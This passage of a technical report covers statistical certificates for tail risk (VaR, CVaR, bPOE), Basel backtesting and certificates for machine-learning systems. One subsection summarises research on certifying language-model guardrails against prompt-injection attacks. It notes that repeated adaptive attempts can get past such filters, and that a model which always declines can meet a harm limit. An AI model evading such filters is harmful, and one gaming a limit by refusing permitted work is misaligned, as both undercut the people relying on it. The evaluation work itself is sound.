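An operator can check a certificate for VaR or an exceedance probability by counting how many later losses exceed the certified level. Counting doesn't work for CVaR or bPOE, because the expected number of losses above a tail average depends on the shape of the tail. Later losses can still refute a CVaR certificate, and statistical scores can rank CVaR forecasts if each comes with a VaR forecast. International banking rules now base capital requirements on CVaR but still require banks' models to be checked by counting losses above VaR.

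### Counting exceedances

Suppose a certificate limits the probability of a loss above v to α. If the limit holds and later uses are independent, the number of losses above v has a binomial distribution with a per-use probability of at most α. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 uses, the expected number is at most 10, and the chance of 16 or more is at most 4.8%. An operator who sees 16 therefore has evidence against the certificate. The test sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, which has probability up to δ, or conditions may have changed since the test. A low count is consistent with the certificate, which gives only an upper bound.

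The check also works if the certified value changes from one use to the next. A bank that forecasts a new VaR(0.01) every day should see a loss larger than the forecast on about 1% of days, however much its portfolio changes.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, applies this check to banks' VaR forecasts over 250 trading days. It calls a day with a loss above VaR an exception, and sorts banks into a green zone (up to four exceptions), an amber zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or more). The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply the following chances of landing in each zone:

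| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee uses three zones because no single threshold gives both a low chance of rejecting a correct model and a low chance of accepting each incorrect one.

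The check is even weaker for rarer losses. If a system certified to fail at most once in 10,000 uses really fails ten times as often, it still has a 78% chance of no failures in 250 uses. An extreme case is the one-year 99.9% VaR that the rules require banks to calculate for the risk that borrowers default. The Basel Committee accepts, in the capital requirements chapter of its *Internal models approach*, that standard backtesting, which compares forecasts with outcomes, cannot validate such a model directly. Each year supplies one outcome, so 95% confidence in the VaR would take 2,995 years without an exceedance. Banks therefore have to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests.

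### Why a tail average has no such count

Counting exceedances works for VaR because a correct forecast fixes their expected number, at least for continuous losses. The expected number of losses above a correct CVaR forecast depends on the loss distribution. If CVaR(0.01) is correct, the expected number of losses above it in 10,000 uses is 50 for uniformly distributed losses, 37 for exponential ones and 25 for Pareto losses with index 2. These numbers follow from the ratios of bPOE to exceedance probability in the third section.

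Later losses can still show that a CVaR certificate is false. If losses are never negative and CVaR(0.01) is at most 10, the probability of a loss of 100,000 or more is at most one in a million per use. The chance of one in the first 1,000 uses is then at most 0.001, so a single such loss is strong evidence against the certificate. A VaR certificate at the same level permits about ten exceedances in 1,000 uses, and this loss would count as only one of them.

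The absence of large losses is much weaker evidence for the certificate. As with the original test, no number of later uses can confirm a CVaR bound without a support bound B or a similar assumption.

### Scores for quantiles and probabilities

A count checks one forecast, but a bank may want to know which of several forecasting methods is best. Once the loss L is known, it can give each forecast x a score S(x, L), where lower is better, and compare the methods' average scores. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a score strictly consistent for a quantity if the true value of that quantity is the only forecast that minimises the expected score. A quantity is elicitable if it has such a score. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, explains that forecasters who earn more for lower scores then have an incentive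 to report the value they believe.

VaR(α) is elicitable when the quantile is unique and the mean loss is finite. A suitable score is

S(x, L) = αx + (L − x)⁺.

This score is α times the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so its mean is lowest when x = VaR(α). For the ten-outcome system with α = 0.2, the true VaR is 6, and forecasts of 4, 6 and 10 have expected scores of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Subtracting αL from the score, which doesn't change the best forecast because αL doesn't depend on it, gives the "pinball loss" that statisticians use to fit quantiles.

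The lowest expected score under this formula is α · CVaR(α), so CVaR measures how well the best VaR forecast scores, but it is not itself the forecast that minimises the score.

For an exceedance probability, let Y be 1 if the loss is above v and 0 otherwise. The score (p − Y)² is strictly consistent, because if the true probability is q, its mean is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Telling two small probabilities apart takes many outcomes. If q is 0.01, it takes about 2,000 uses for the expected gap between forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 to reach twice its standard error.

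A score is the wrong tool for checking a certificate, however, because it penalizes overestimates as well as underestimates. If q is 0.01, a certified upper bound of 0.02 is true and one of 0.005 is false. But 0.005 is closer to q, so it has the better expected score.

### Why CVaR and bPOE have no score of their own

Suppose system A always loses 1, while system B loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The worst half of B's outcomes is split equally between losses of 2 and 0, so both systems have a CVaR(0.5) of 1.

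Now suppose a fair coin decides which system runs. The loss is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 with probability 3/8. The worst half of outcomes includes all the losses of 2 and 3/8 of probability at a loss of 1, so

CVaR(0.5) = (2 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8)/0.5 = 1.25.

If CVaR had a strictly consistent score, a forecast of 1 would have a lower expected score than 1.25 for both A and B. It would then also have a lower expected score for the mixture, which is the average of the two. But the mixture's true CVaR is 1.25, so no such score can exist. The argument also works without atoms, since spreading each loss over a very short interval and shifting the systems to keep their CVaRs at 1 leaves the mixture's CVaR close to 1.25. Emmer and colleagues credit this type of argument to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting.

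The argument also shows that no function of the forecast and the loss can replace the count by having a mean of zero exactly when the CVaR forecast is right. If one did, its mean at a forecast of 1 would be zero for A and for B, and therefore for their mixture, whose CVaR is not 1.

bPOE fails for the same reason, because two systems with a bPOE of α at threshold v both have a CVaR(α) of v, and mixing them can raise that CVaR. System A is not a suitable example here, since its mean and largest loss are both 1. Replace it with a system that loses 1.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise. At v = 1, this system and B both have a bPOE of 0.5, but their equal mixture has a bPOE of 0.625. A score that favoured 0.5 for each system would also favour 0.5 for the mixture.

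Some coherent measures do have a score. The expectile at level τ is the value e for which

τ · E[(L − e)⁺] = (1 − τ) · E[(e − L)⁺].

The τ-expectile is the mean when τ = 1/2, and higher values of τ give more weight to large losses. Emmer and colleagues report that expectiles are the only coherent, elicitable measures that depend on the loss distribution alone, but they see too little evidence to replace CVaR with expectiles. One drawback is that expectiles can show a benefit from diversification even when two losses always rise and fall together.

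### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, for distributions with a finite mean and a unique quantile at level α. This disproved a conjecture that such pairs were generally impossible unless they were a relabelling of quantities that are each elicitable, as the mean and variance are. For a VaR forecast t and a positive CVaR forecast c, one of their scores is equivalent to

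S(t, c, L) = ln c + [t + (L − t)⁺/α]/c.

The mean of the expression in square brackets is smallest when t is VaR(α), and its minimum is CVaR(α). With this t, the expected score is ln c + CVaR(α)/c, which is smallest when c equals CVaR(α). The mixture example no longer causes a contradiction, because A and B have different VaRs, 1 and 0, and therefore different correct pairs.

The same construction works for bPOE. If exactly one value of a minimises the hinge formula in the third section, then ln p + (a(L − v) + 1)⁺/p is a strictly consistent score for the pair (a, p), where p is a positive bPOE forecast.

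A bank can therefore compare models that forecast both VaR and CVaR, and expect the correct model to score best in the long run. But the score depends on both forecasts together. The ten-outcome system has a VaR(0.2) of 6 and a CVaR(0.2) of 12. Forecasting a VaR of 6 and a CVaR of 10 gives an expected score of 3.50, while forecasting 10 and 12 gives 3.65. The first forecast has the lower, better score even though only the second has the right CVaR.

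The ranking of incorrect forecasts also depends on which score the bank chooses. Replacing ln c with √c, and dividing the square brackets by √c instead of c, gives another strictly consistent score. Suppose two forecasters both report the correct VaR of 6, but one reports a CVaR of 7 and the other 21. The forecaster who reports 21 ranks higher under the logarithmic score but lower under the square-root score. Fissler and Ziegel leave open which score is best in practice.

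For continuous losses, Emmer and colleagues suggest checking CVaR in two steps. The bank first scores the VaR forecast, then treats it as fixed and scores a forecast of the mean loss beyond it, which is an ordinary average. But if the VaR forecast is wrong, the second step evaluates the average of a different tail from the one that defines CVaR.

Neither method supplies information about losses that have not yet occurred. The system in the second section, which loses 100,000 once in a million uses and nothing otherwise, has a VaR(0.01) of 0 and a CVaR(0.01) of 10. Over 10,000 uses, there is a 99% chance of no loss at all. If no loss occurs, a forecaster who reports a CVaR of 1 gets a better score than one who reports the correct value of 10.

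### The Basel Committee's move to expected shortfall

Under the Basel Committee's earlier rules, banks that used their own models calculated capital for trading losses from a ten-day VaR at 99%. The framework the Committee adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019 instead requires expected shortfall, the banking term for CVaR, at 97.5%.

For normally distributed losses, VaR at 99% and expected shortfall at 97.5% are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. With heavier tails the difference is larger, and expected shortfall is about 11% above VaR for Pareto losses with index 3 and 26% above it for index 2. The new rules also require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress.

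Adoption is slow. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have implemented the framework, but very few banks worldwide use internal models under it. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that the Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already apply the framework, both chose instead the standardised approach, in which regulators prescribe the calculation.

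In the EU, the framework becomes binding on 1 January 2027. The UK will apply most of its version on the same date, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026) confirms that the rules for internal models will start a year later. Until then, UK banks keep their existing model permissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that reforms should increase the use of internal models only slightly.

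### Backtests that still count VaR exceptions

Although expected shortfall now determines capital, the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still requires banks to compare daily losses with a one-day VaR. The Committee chose one day because a bank's positions can change substantially over longer periods. Banks count exceptions separately for actual losses and for the losses they would have had without trading that day, and use the higher count.

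For the bank as a whole, the check uses VaR at 99%. The multiplier on capital is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 with five exceptions and 2.00 in the red zone. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the "99%" VaR is actually a 98% VaR. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is 13%, and for a normal distribution the 99% quantile is also about 13% larger than the 98% quantile. The penalty therefore raises the charge by enough to correct an error in a quantile, although the charge is based on a tail average.

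Each trading desk must also pass a check at both 97.5% and 99%. A desk has to use the standardised approach if it has more than 30 exceptions at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99%. A correct model would average about six and 2.5 exceptions, respectively. The limits are lenient enough that a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days has a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

The counts also leave much of expected shortfall unchecked. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. The worst 1% of days make up 40% of that tail, and the counts don't measure how large the losses on those days are. A model that gets both quantiles right but understates every excess over the 99% VaR by a factor of ten passes as often as a correct model.

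A second test, the profit and loss attribution test, compares the daily profits and losses in a desk's risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems. It measures the correlation between their ranks and the largest gap between their distribution functions. The gap must be below 0.09 for a green result. If the risk model greatly understates the losses on the worst 2.5% of days but keeps all days in the right order, the rank correlation is perfect and the gap is at most about 0.025, so the desk passes easily.

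The European Commission has decided that EU banks should use this test only for monitoring until the end of 2029, because desks have failed it for reasons that may be unrelated to defects in their models. The measure takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council do not object, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, reports that the European Banking Authority may propose further changes to the test before the end of 2026.

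## What have certificates for machine-learning systems guaranteed so far?

Published certificates for machine-learning systems mostly bound failure probabilities, at levels between about 1% and 30%. Fewer cover tail averages. One method certifies the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, and another gives an only approximately valid bound. A proposal to certify failure rates of one in a billion, as in aviation, relies on extending a normal distribution far beyond the data.

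### Failure rates of control policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for control software that a vendor supplies as a black box. The software is a policy, a program that chooses a robot's next action, trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. For the experiments, the researchers trained 12 policies, using four algorithms on three simulated robots.

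The loss is 1 if an episode (one simulated run) misses its goal or accumulates a safety cost above 100, and 0 otherwise. Counting both kinds of failure prevents a policy from passing by doing nothing or by ignoring hazards. One policy for a simulated car completed its task in all 10,000 episodes, but its safety cost exceeded 100 in 19.5% of them.

GS and colleagues ran 10,000 independent episodes for each policy and each noise setting. They computed Clopper–Pearson bounds with δ = 0.10, divided over nine noise settings, and accepted a policy if its bound was at most 5%. Without added noise, two of the 12 policies passed. The best algorithm gave these results:

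| Simulated robot | Episodes that failed | Certified bound | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | Yes |
| Point robot | 2.87% | 3.28% | Yes |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | No |

For the ant, the certificate means that, with at least 90% confidence, the policy fails in at most 1.04% of episodes in this simulator without added noise. It applies to that trained policy, not to the algorithm that produced it. The correction for nine settings doesn't account for choosing between policies, so a customer who tests four and buys whichever passes should also divide δ by four.

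Small changes in the test conditions can matter much more than sampling error. Adding 5% random noise to the point robot's observations raised its failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%. A safe operating region is mapped from the noise settings that pass, but the bounds hold only at the tested settings. Extending them to the levels in between requires an assumption about how failures change with noise.

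The choice of threshold matters just as much. Under small adversarial disturbances, the ant's bound averaged 3.2% with a safety budget of 100, 38% with a budget of 50 and 80% with a budget of 25, the cost limit that the training algorithm had used.

GS and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower bound on the average reward. For the point robot, the average was 21.7 and the certified lower bound was −278. This margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed reward range of 20,000, and reducing the margin to 1 would take 90,000 times as many episodes. For the ant, whose average reward was 2,881, the same margin gives a bound of 2,581, which is still useful.

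The safety costs would also support a certificate for a tail average. The ant's cost never exceeded 100 in the 10,000 noise-free episodes, and the margins in the paper imply a maximum cost of 1,000. With the threshold fixed at 100 and the same confidence error, the method from the sixth section gives a bound of about 140 on CVaR(0.01). A customer would then have a limit on the average of the worst 1% of costs, whereas the failure probability doesn't show how large those costs are.

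### Missed attacks on language models

A guardrail is a filter that blocks harmful inputs to a language model or harmful outputs from it. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose language model as the filter and change only its written instructions, the system prompt. The loss is 1 if the filter lets through an attack, such as an instruction hidden in a document. Among prompts with a certified limit on missed attacks, they choose the one that lets the most harmless messages through.

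The first method generates 20 prompts from training data and then tests them on separate attacks. Dividing δ = 0.10 among the prompts leaves 0.005 for each. For a prompt to be certified as having a missed-attack rate of at most 10%, it can miss at most about 67 of the 903 attacks in the larger prompt-injection collection (7.4%), but only five of the 149 in the smaller one (3.4%). The method found no certifiable prompt in four of 12 combinations of filter model, collection and limit.

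The second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results. This could invalidate the certificate, because later prompts might overfit the certification data. The method therefore first calculates a bound from the training data, and reports that bound unless the certification data contradict it. Each check reveals little about the certification data and uses up part of δ. The method certified a prompt in all 12 combinations.

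Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on held-out test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second method on 50 random splits of the data at each of two limits. It certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and none of these prompts exceeded its limit on the test data. With δ = 0.10, up to about ten false certificates would have been consistent with the guarantee, so the bounds were conservative here.

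A certificate at the strictest limit means that, with 90% confidence, the prompt misses at most 10% of attacks drawn from the same source as the test attacks. The 10% limit counts every miss equally, whether the attack is a harmless prank or steals a password. It also applies to single attempts, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.1, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

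Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately, with up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. At most 7% of the attacks got past the prompt with the 10% limit, compared with 80% for a prompt optimised without a limit. This is encouraging, but with two successes out of 30, the true rate could be as high as 19.5% at 95% confidence. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

### A regulator's limit and a fitted normal curve

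Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions in advance, and that developers then use statistical tools to show that their systems meet the limit. (Levy and Perl write δ for the failure probability and α for the confidence error, the reverse of this report's convention.) As an example, they describe the procedure for an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements.

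The proposal relies on two existing tools. The first, *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), estimates how often small random disturbances make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer about one image. It disturbs the image hundreds or thousands of times and records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses it to calculate the probability that a score exceeds a threshold such as 60%.

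If a statistical test rejects a normal distribution for the scores, RoMA transforms them and tests again. If the second test also rejects it, RoMA gives no result. Only 1,282 of 10,000 images had normally distributed scores before the transformation.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over a category of images, such as aeroplanes. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per category and applied Hoeffding's inequality to the average. The final bound therefore combines steps with different kinds of support:

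| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Estimate the failure probability for one image | Fitted normal distribution, with no margin for error in the fit |
| Generalise from 100 images to the whole category | Hoeffding's inequality, if the range of the per-image results is known |
| Choose that range | Five standard deviations either side of the mean, justified by another normal distribution |

When the limit is very small, RoMA's result depends mostly on the fit in the first row. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 10,000 normally distributed scores is typically less than four above it. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 causes a confident error for some unrelated reason. A sample of 10,000 will include no such disturbance 90% of the time, and its scores can look normally distributed. RoMA's estimate could then be 10⁻⁹ when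 the true probability is 10,000 times as high.

Even if the scores are normal, their mean and standard deviation are estimated from a sample. With 500 scores, adding an approximate 95% margin for error in those estimates would raise an estimated probability of 10⁻⁹ about sevenfold.

Hoeffding's inequality cannot correct any of this because it only accounts for the choice of images. It also requires a guaranteed range, and the only one available without further assumptions is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality only shows that the average has at most a 61% chance of being too favourable by more than five percentage points. Levy and colleagues report a chance below 0.16% because they use a much narrower range, estimated from the data.

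That narrower range is hard to justify. For the ship category, the reported figure implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 around an average robustness of 0.995. Robustness can't exceed 1, which is only about a sixth of a standard deviation above that average, so the results for individual ships cannot be close to normally distributed.

The five-point tolerance is also 50 million times the braking limit. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. For results between 0 and 1, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A Clopper–Pearson test would need 4.6 billion failure-free trials for the same limit and confidence.

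Levy and Perl support RoMA by citing comparisons with exact calculations for small aircraft-collision networks, where the results differed by less than 1%. This supports using RoMA to compare fairly common failure rates, but an error of that size could hide a failure rate millions of times above 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normally distributed, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

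The certificate also leaves out some ordinary errors. gRoMA skips images that the classifier already gets wrong, which made up 6.3% of the experiment's test set. RoMA does not count wrong answers below the confidence threshold, on the reasoning that the system would warn its operator. Both choices are defensible in a test of robustness, but a regulator who wants to limit all failures would have to count these errors too.

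The regulatory part of the proposal does not depend on these tools. A regulator could set a limit of 1% and accept a Clopper–Pearson certificate based on 299 trials without a failure. Only much lower limits require extrapolation or some other evidence.

### Certified quantiles

Quantile Risk Control, Snell and colleagues' method from the second section, bounds a predictor's whole loss distribution at once, so a user can decide afterwards whether to report the mean, VaR or CVaR.

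The method gives the bound at each observed loss the same probability of failing, set so that all the bounds hold together with probability 0.95. This makes them tighter in the tail than DKW bounds. A version for CVaR leaves out the smaller losses, which don't affect the tail, and so gets tighter bounds for the larger ones.

In the object-recognition experiment, a neural network gives each of 80 types of object a score, and the predictor lists those above a threshold. The loss balances missed objects against wrongly listed ones. The best method for each measure gave these results:

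| Measure | Certified bound | Value on test data | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 | 15% |
| VaR(0.1) | 0.166 | 0.132 | 26% |
| CVaR(0.1) | 0.419 | 0.207 | 102% |

The last row means that, with 95% confidence, the average loss on the worst 10% of images is at most 0.419. A useless predictor that always listed all 80 types would score 0.5 on every image under this kind of loss, so the guarantee is only slightly better than that, although the actual performance is much better.

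Snell and colleagues also use the bounds to choose the threshold, after dividing δ among the candidates. The threshold with the lowest bound on the mean can differ from the one with the lowest bound on CVaR. With one of their methods, choosing for the mean gave bounds of 0.088 on the mean and 0.472 on CVaR, while choosing for CVaR gave 0.107 and 0.453.

*Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (Santra, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) certifies a planned course of operation, such as a vehicle's lane change. The case study is a chemical process that grows crystals, with two uncertain physical parameters. The loss is the amount by which the process exceeds a quality limit at a given time. They aim to show that VaR(0.1) is at most zero for two limits at 301 times, so that each limit has at most a 10% chance of being violated at each time.

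The paper applies the DKW inequality to all 602 combinations, with a total confidence error of 0.05. This requires at least 505 samples, but the case study uses 200, so the paper describes the results as risk indicators rather than formal certificates.

With an order-statistic bound, 200 samples would have been enough. Dividing the confidence error among the 602 combinations leaves about 0.00008 for each, which requires only 90 samples. With 200, the sixth-largest loss for each combination is a valid certificate, and all 602 certificates hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

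Even a valid certificate of this kind would allow a violation somewhere in almost every run, because each combination may fail 10% of the time and the failures may occur in different runs. A tester can get a guarantee for the whole run by defining the loss as the largest excess over either limit at any of the 301 times. This gives one loss per sample, so the tester does not have to divide δ. The thirteenth-largest of 200 such losses is a 95% certificate for VaR(0.1). If it is at most zero, at least 90% of runs satisfy both limits at all the times checked. This test is stricter, so a course that passes the first may fail it.

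Santra and colleagues replace the simulator with an approximation, either a polynomial or a model learned from data, which cuts the time to evaluate the risk from about seven seconds to between 0.03 and 0.19 milliseconds. The certificate then needs a bound on the approximation error that holds for every parameter value. If the bound fails for a fraction η of parameter values, the permitted violation rate rises from 10% to 10% plus η. A validation sample can put an upper limit on η but can't show that η is zero.

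### Tail averages of human ratings

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) aim to limit the CVaR of a language model's worst responses, as rated by people. Human ratings are expensive, so a program scores the responses during operation. For each prompt, the model generates several responses, and the system keeps those the program scores below a threshold. The loss is the worst human rating among these. If the system keeps none, the model declines to answer and the loss is zero.

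Raising the threshold lets more responses through, so the loss cannot fall. Chen and colleagues collect human ratings for a sample of prompts and estimate CVaR at each threshold. They add a margin based on the normal distribution to get an upper bound, then choose the highest threshold for which the bound is within the limit there and at every lower threshold. The guarantee holds even if the machine scores agree poorly with the human ratings, but the system then has to reject more good responses to meet the limit.

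The paper's introduction describes a guarantee for finite samples, but the main theorem holds only as the number of prompts goes to infinity. The guarantee is therefore that, for a large enough sample, the confidence that CVaR is within the limit is approximately at least 1 − δ. The sample size needed depends on the unknown tail.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets a response rated 1, and all other responses are rated practically zero. CVaR(0.05) is then 0.02. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains no harmful response 37% of the time, and in those cases both the estimate and its margin are close to zero. With δ = 0.05, the method would be wrong more than seven times as often as intended. The paper also describes more conservative finite-sample alternatives that use the same kinds of bounds as Snell and colleagues.

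Declining to answer counts as zero loss, so a model that always declines meets any limit. GS and colleagues avoid this in their robot tests by counting an unfinished task as a failure. For language models, someone has to check separately how often the model answers.

In the basic setup, human ratings define the loss and machine scores only select the responses. Chen and colleagues also allow a loss computed by a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. They say such rewards capture only the order of preferences. A CVaR bound on them would still depend on the spacing between scores, so a VaR bound would be easier to interpret.

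### With high probability, on average or in the long run

All the certificates so far are meant to hold with high probability over the test sample. Other methods for learned systems give weaker guarantees that sound similar.

Suppose a filter gives every attack a suspicion score and blocks those at or above a threshold. A tester sets the threshold at the lowest score among 99 sampled attacks. The filter then misses the next attack only if its score is the lowest of all 100. If there are no ties, each of the 100 attacks is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the probability of a miss is 1/100. The missed-attack rate therefore averages 1% over all the samples the tester might have drawn.

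For a particular sample, however, the rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁹⁹, so it is above 1% in 37% of samples and above 3% in 5% of them. The tester needs 299 attacks to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%.

Conformal risk control extends this idea to losses between 0 and B that never fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. The tester chooses the most permissive threshold for which

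(sum of the n sampled losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ c.

The extra B stands in for the next, unknown loss. If the tester could use that loss's true value instead, the chosen threshold would be at least as permissive. With that threshold, the n + 1 losses would average at most c, so by symmetry the next one would have a mean of at most c. The threshold the tester actually uses is at least as strict, so its mean loss cannot be higher.

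The same argument works for CVaR if the tester fixes t in advance and replaces the loss with its excess over t. Limiting the mean excess to α(c − t) limits CVaR(α) to c on average over samples. If the losses are non-negative, Markov's inequality then gives only a weak high-probability bound, that CVaR is at most 20c with 95% confidence.

A long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of losses. After each use k, the system changes its threshold λ according to the loss:

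λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η(c − Lₖ).

A loss above c makes the system stricter, and a loss below c makes it more permissive. Adding up the changes over N uses gives

average loss = c + (λ₁ − λ_N₊₁)/(ηN).

If the threshold starts at 1, losses are between 0 and 1, and the loss is always zero at thresholds of zero or below, then the threshold can't fall below −η. The average loss over N uses is therefore at most c + (1 + η)/(ηN). With c = η = 0.01, this limit is about 2% after 10,000 uses and 1.01% after a million. The limit holds even if conditions change or someone chooses the inputs to make losses large.

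For CVaR, the system again uses the excess over t. The extra term is divided by α, so it is 100 times as large when α = 0.01. After 10,000 uses the term is 1.01, which is too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1. After a million uses it is about 0.01.

| Type of guarantee | What a 1% limit on failures means |
|---|---|
| High probability, δ = 0.05 | At most 5% of test samples lead to a system that fails more than 1% of the time |
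| Average over samples | The failure rate averages at most 1% over possible samples, but may be higher for the one in use |
| Long run | The share of past uses that failed approaches 1% or less, with no limit on the chance of failure in the next use |

The long-run guarantee requires the loss to be observed after every use, which may be impossible if harm appears months later. It also permits clusters of failures. In the example above, about 100 failures in a row can occur before the threshold reaches zero. This may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a system that can cause a fatal accident.

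### Tail levels reached and data used

The next table lists the strictest limits in three of the experiments and in the aviation proposal, and the number of failure-free trials that a Clopper–Pearson or order-statistic bound would need for each. The values of δ include corrections for testing several settings, prompts or times.

| Work | Strictest limit or tail level | δ for each test | Samples used | Failure-free trials needed |
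|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.011 | 10,000 | 88 |
| Jawad and colleagues, first method | 0.10 | 0.005 | 149 or 903 attacks | 51 |
| Santra and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.00008 | 200 | 90 |
| Levy and Perl | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | None | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

For the robot policies, failures limited the certified rates more than sample size did. With no failures, 10,000 episodes would have certified a rate of about 0.045%, and they did certify that rate for the ant's safety cost alone. When missed goals also counted as failures, the ant failed 0.81% of the time, so even unlimited testing could not have lowered its bound from 1.04% to below 0.81%. More data would help with the smaller guardrail collection, because a prompt that misses 5% of attacks meets a 10% limit but would usually fail a test with only 149 attacks.

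The strictest level for tail averages in the object-recognition experiment was α = 0.1. Both CVaR methods get their support bound from the scale of the loss, which is a score between 0 and 1 or a rating with a fixed maximum. The certificate therefore doesn't limit how severe the harms with the top rating are, as with the capped scores in the seventh section.

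## Which quantity answers a safety requirement stated as a failure rate?

A requirement such as "at most 1% of uses may fail" limits an exceedance probability, so a certified bound on that probability, or on the matching quantile, answers it exactly. If every use either passes or fails, CVaR and bPOE equal the failure rate multiplied by a constant, up to a maximum of 1. If losses are graded, a CVaR or bPOE certificate at the failure threshold also proves that the system meets the rate, but some systems that meet the rate cannot get such a certificate.

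### Failure rates as exceedance probabilities

Suppose a use fails when its loss L is above a threshold v, and the permitted failure rate is r. The requirement is then P(L > v) ≤ r, which is equivalent to VaR(r) ≤ v, as the second section showed. A test of either inequality may still reject a system that meets the requirement because of sampling error, but not because of the choice of quantity.

The rate means little until someone also fixes v. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had trouble choosing v, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1973, the staff of its predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and counted as serious any accident that exposed people to more than 25 rem of radiation. In 1976, an advisory committee proposed the same rate for accidents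 about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The second proposal is much weaker, because an accident can exceed the dose limit without killing anyone.

In 1986, the NRC proposed a limit of one "large release" of radioactive material per million reactor-years, but did not define a large release. Its staff worked on a definition until 1993. They concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the agency's health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. For operating reactors, the NRC later adopted a guideline of one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years. "Early" means before people nearby have evacuated, so the release could cause prompt health effects.

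### When every use passes or fails

Let the loss be 1 for a failure, which has probability p, and 0 for a success. The loss exceeds 0 with probability p and never exceeds 1. The smallest level that it exceeds with probability at most α is therefore

VaR(α) = 0 if p ≤ α, and 1 if p > α.

CVaR(α) is the average of VaR(u) over u from 0 to α. VaR(u) is 1 when u is below p and 0 otherwise. If p is below α, the integral is p, and if not, it is α. Dividing by α gives

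CVaR(α) = min(1, p/α).

For a threshold v between 0 and 1, bPOE is the tail level at which CVaR equals v. Setting p/α = v gives α = p/v. If p is v or more, the mean loss is at least v and bPOE is 1 by definition, so

bPOE(v) = min(1, p/v).

Shapiro and Li give the same formulas for VaR and CVaR, except that they print a VaR of 1 when p equals α, although their own definition gives 0. The correct value matters for a system that fails at exactly the permitted rate, because a requirement of "at most 1%" allows 1%.

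| Failure probability p | VaR(0.01) | CVaR(0.01) | bPOE at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VaR shows only whether the system meets the limit, not by how much. CVaR shows the margin, but only as a rescaled failure rate, and it has the same value at failure rates of 1% and 60%. A tester can divide a certified bound on the failure rate p by α to get a CVaR certificate with the same confidence error and no further trials.

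To restate a permitted failure rate r as a limit on CVaR(α), the tester has to choose an α above r and set the limit to r/α. If α equalled r, the limit would be 1, which every system meets. With α set to 0.01, a failure rate of at most 0.1% corresponds to a CVaR(0.01) of at most 0.1. This rescaling can cause mistakes, because a CVaR(0.01) of at most 0.01 may look like a 1% failure rate but permits only 0.01%.

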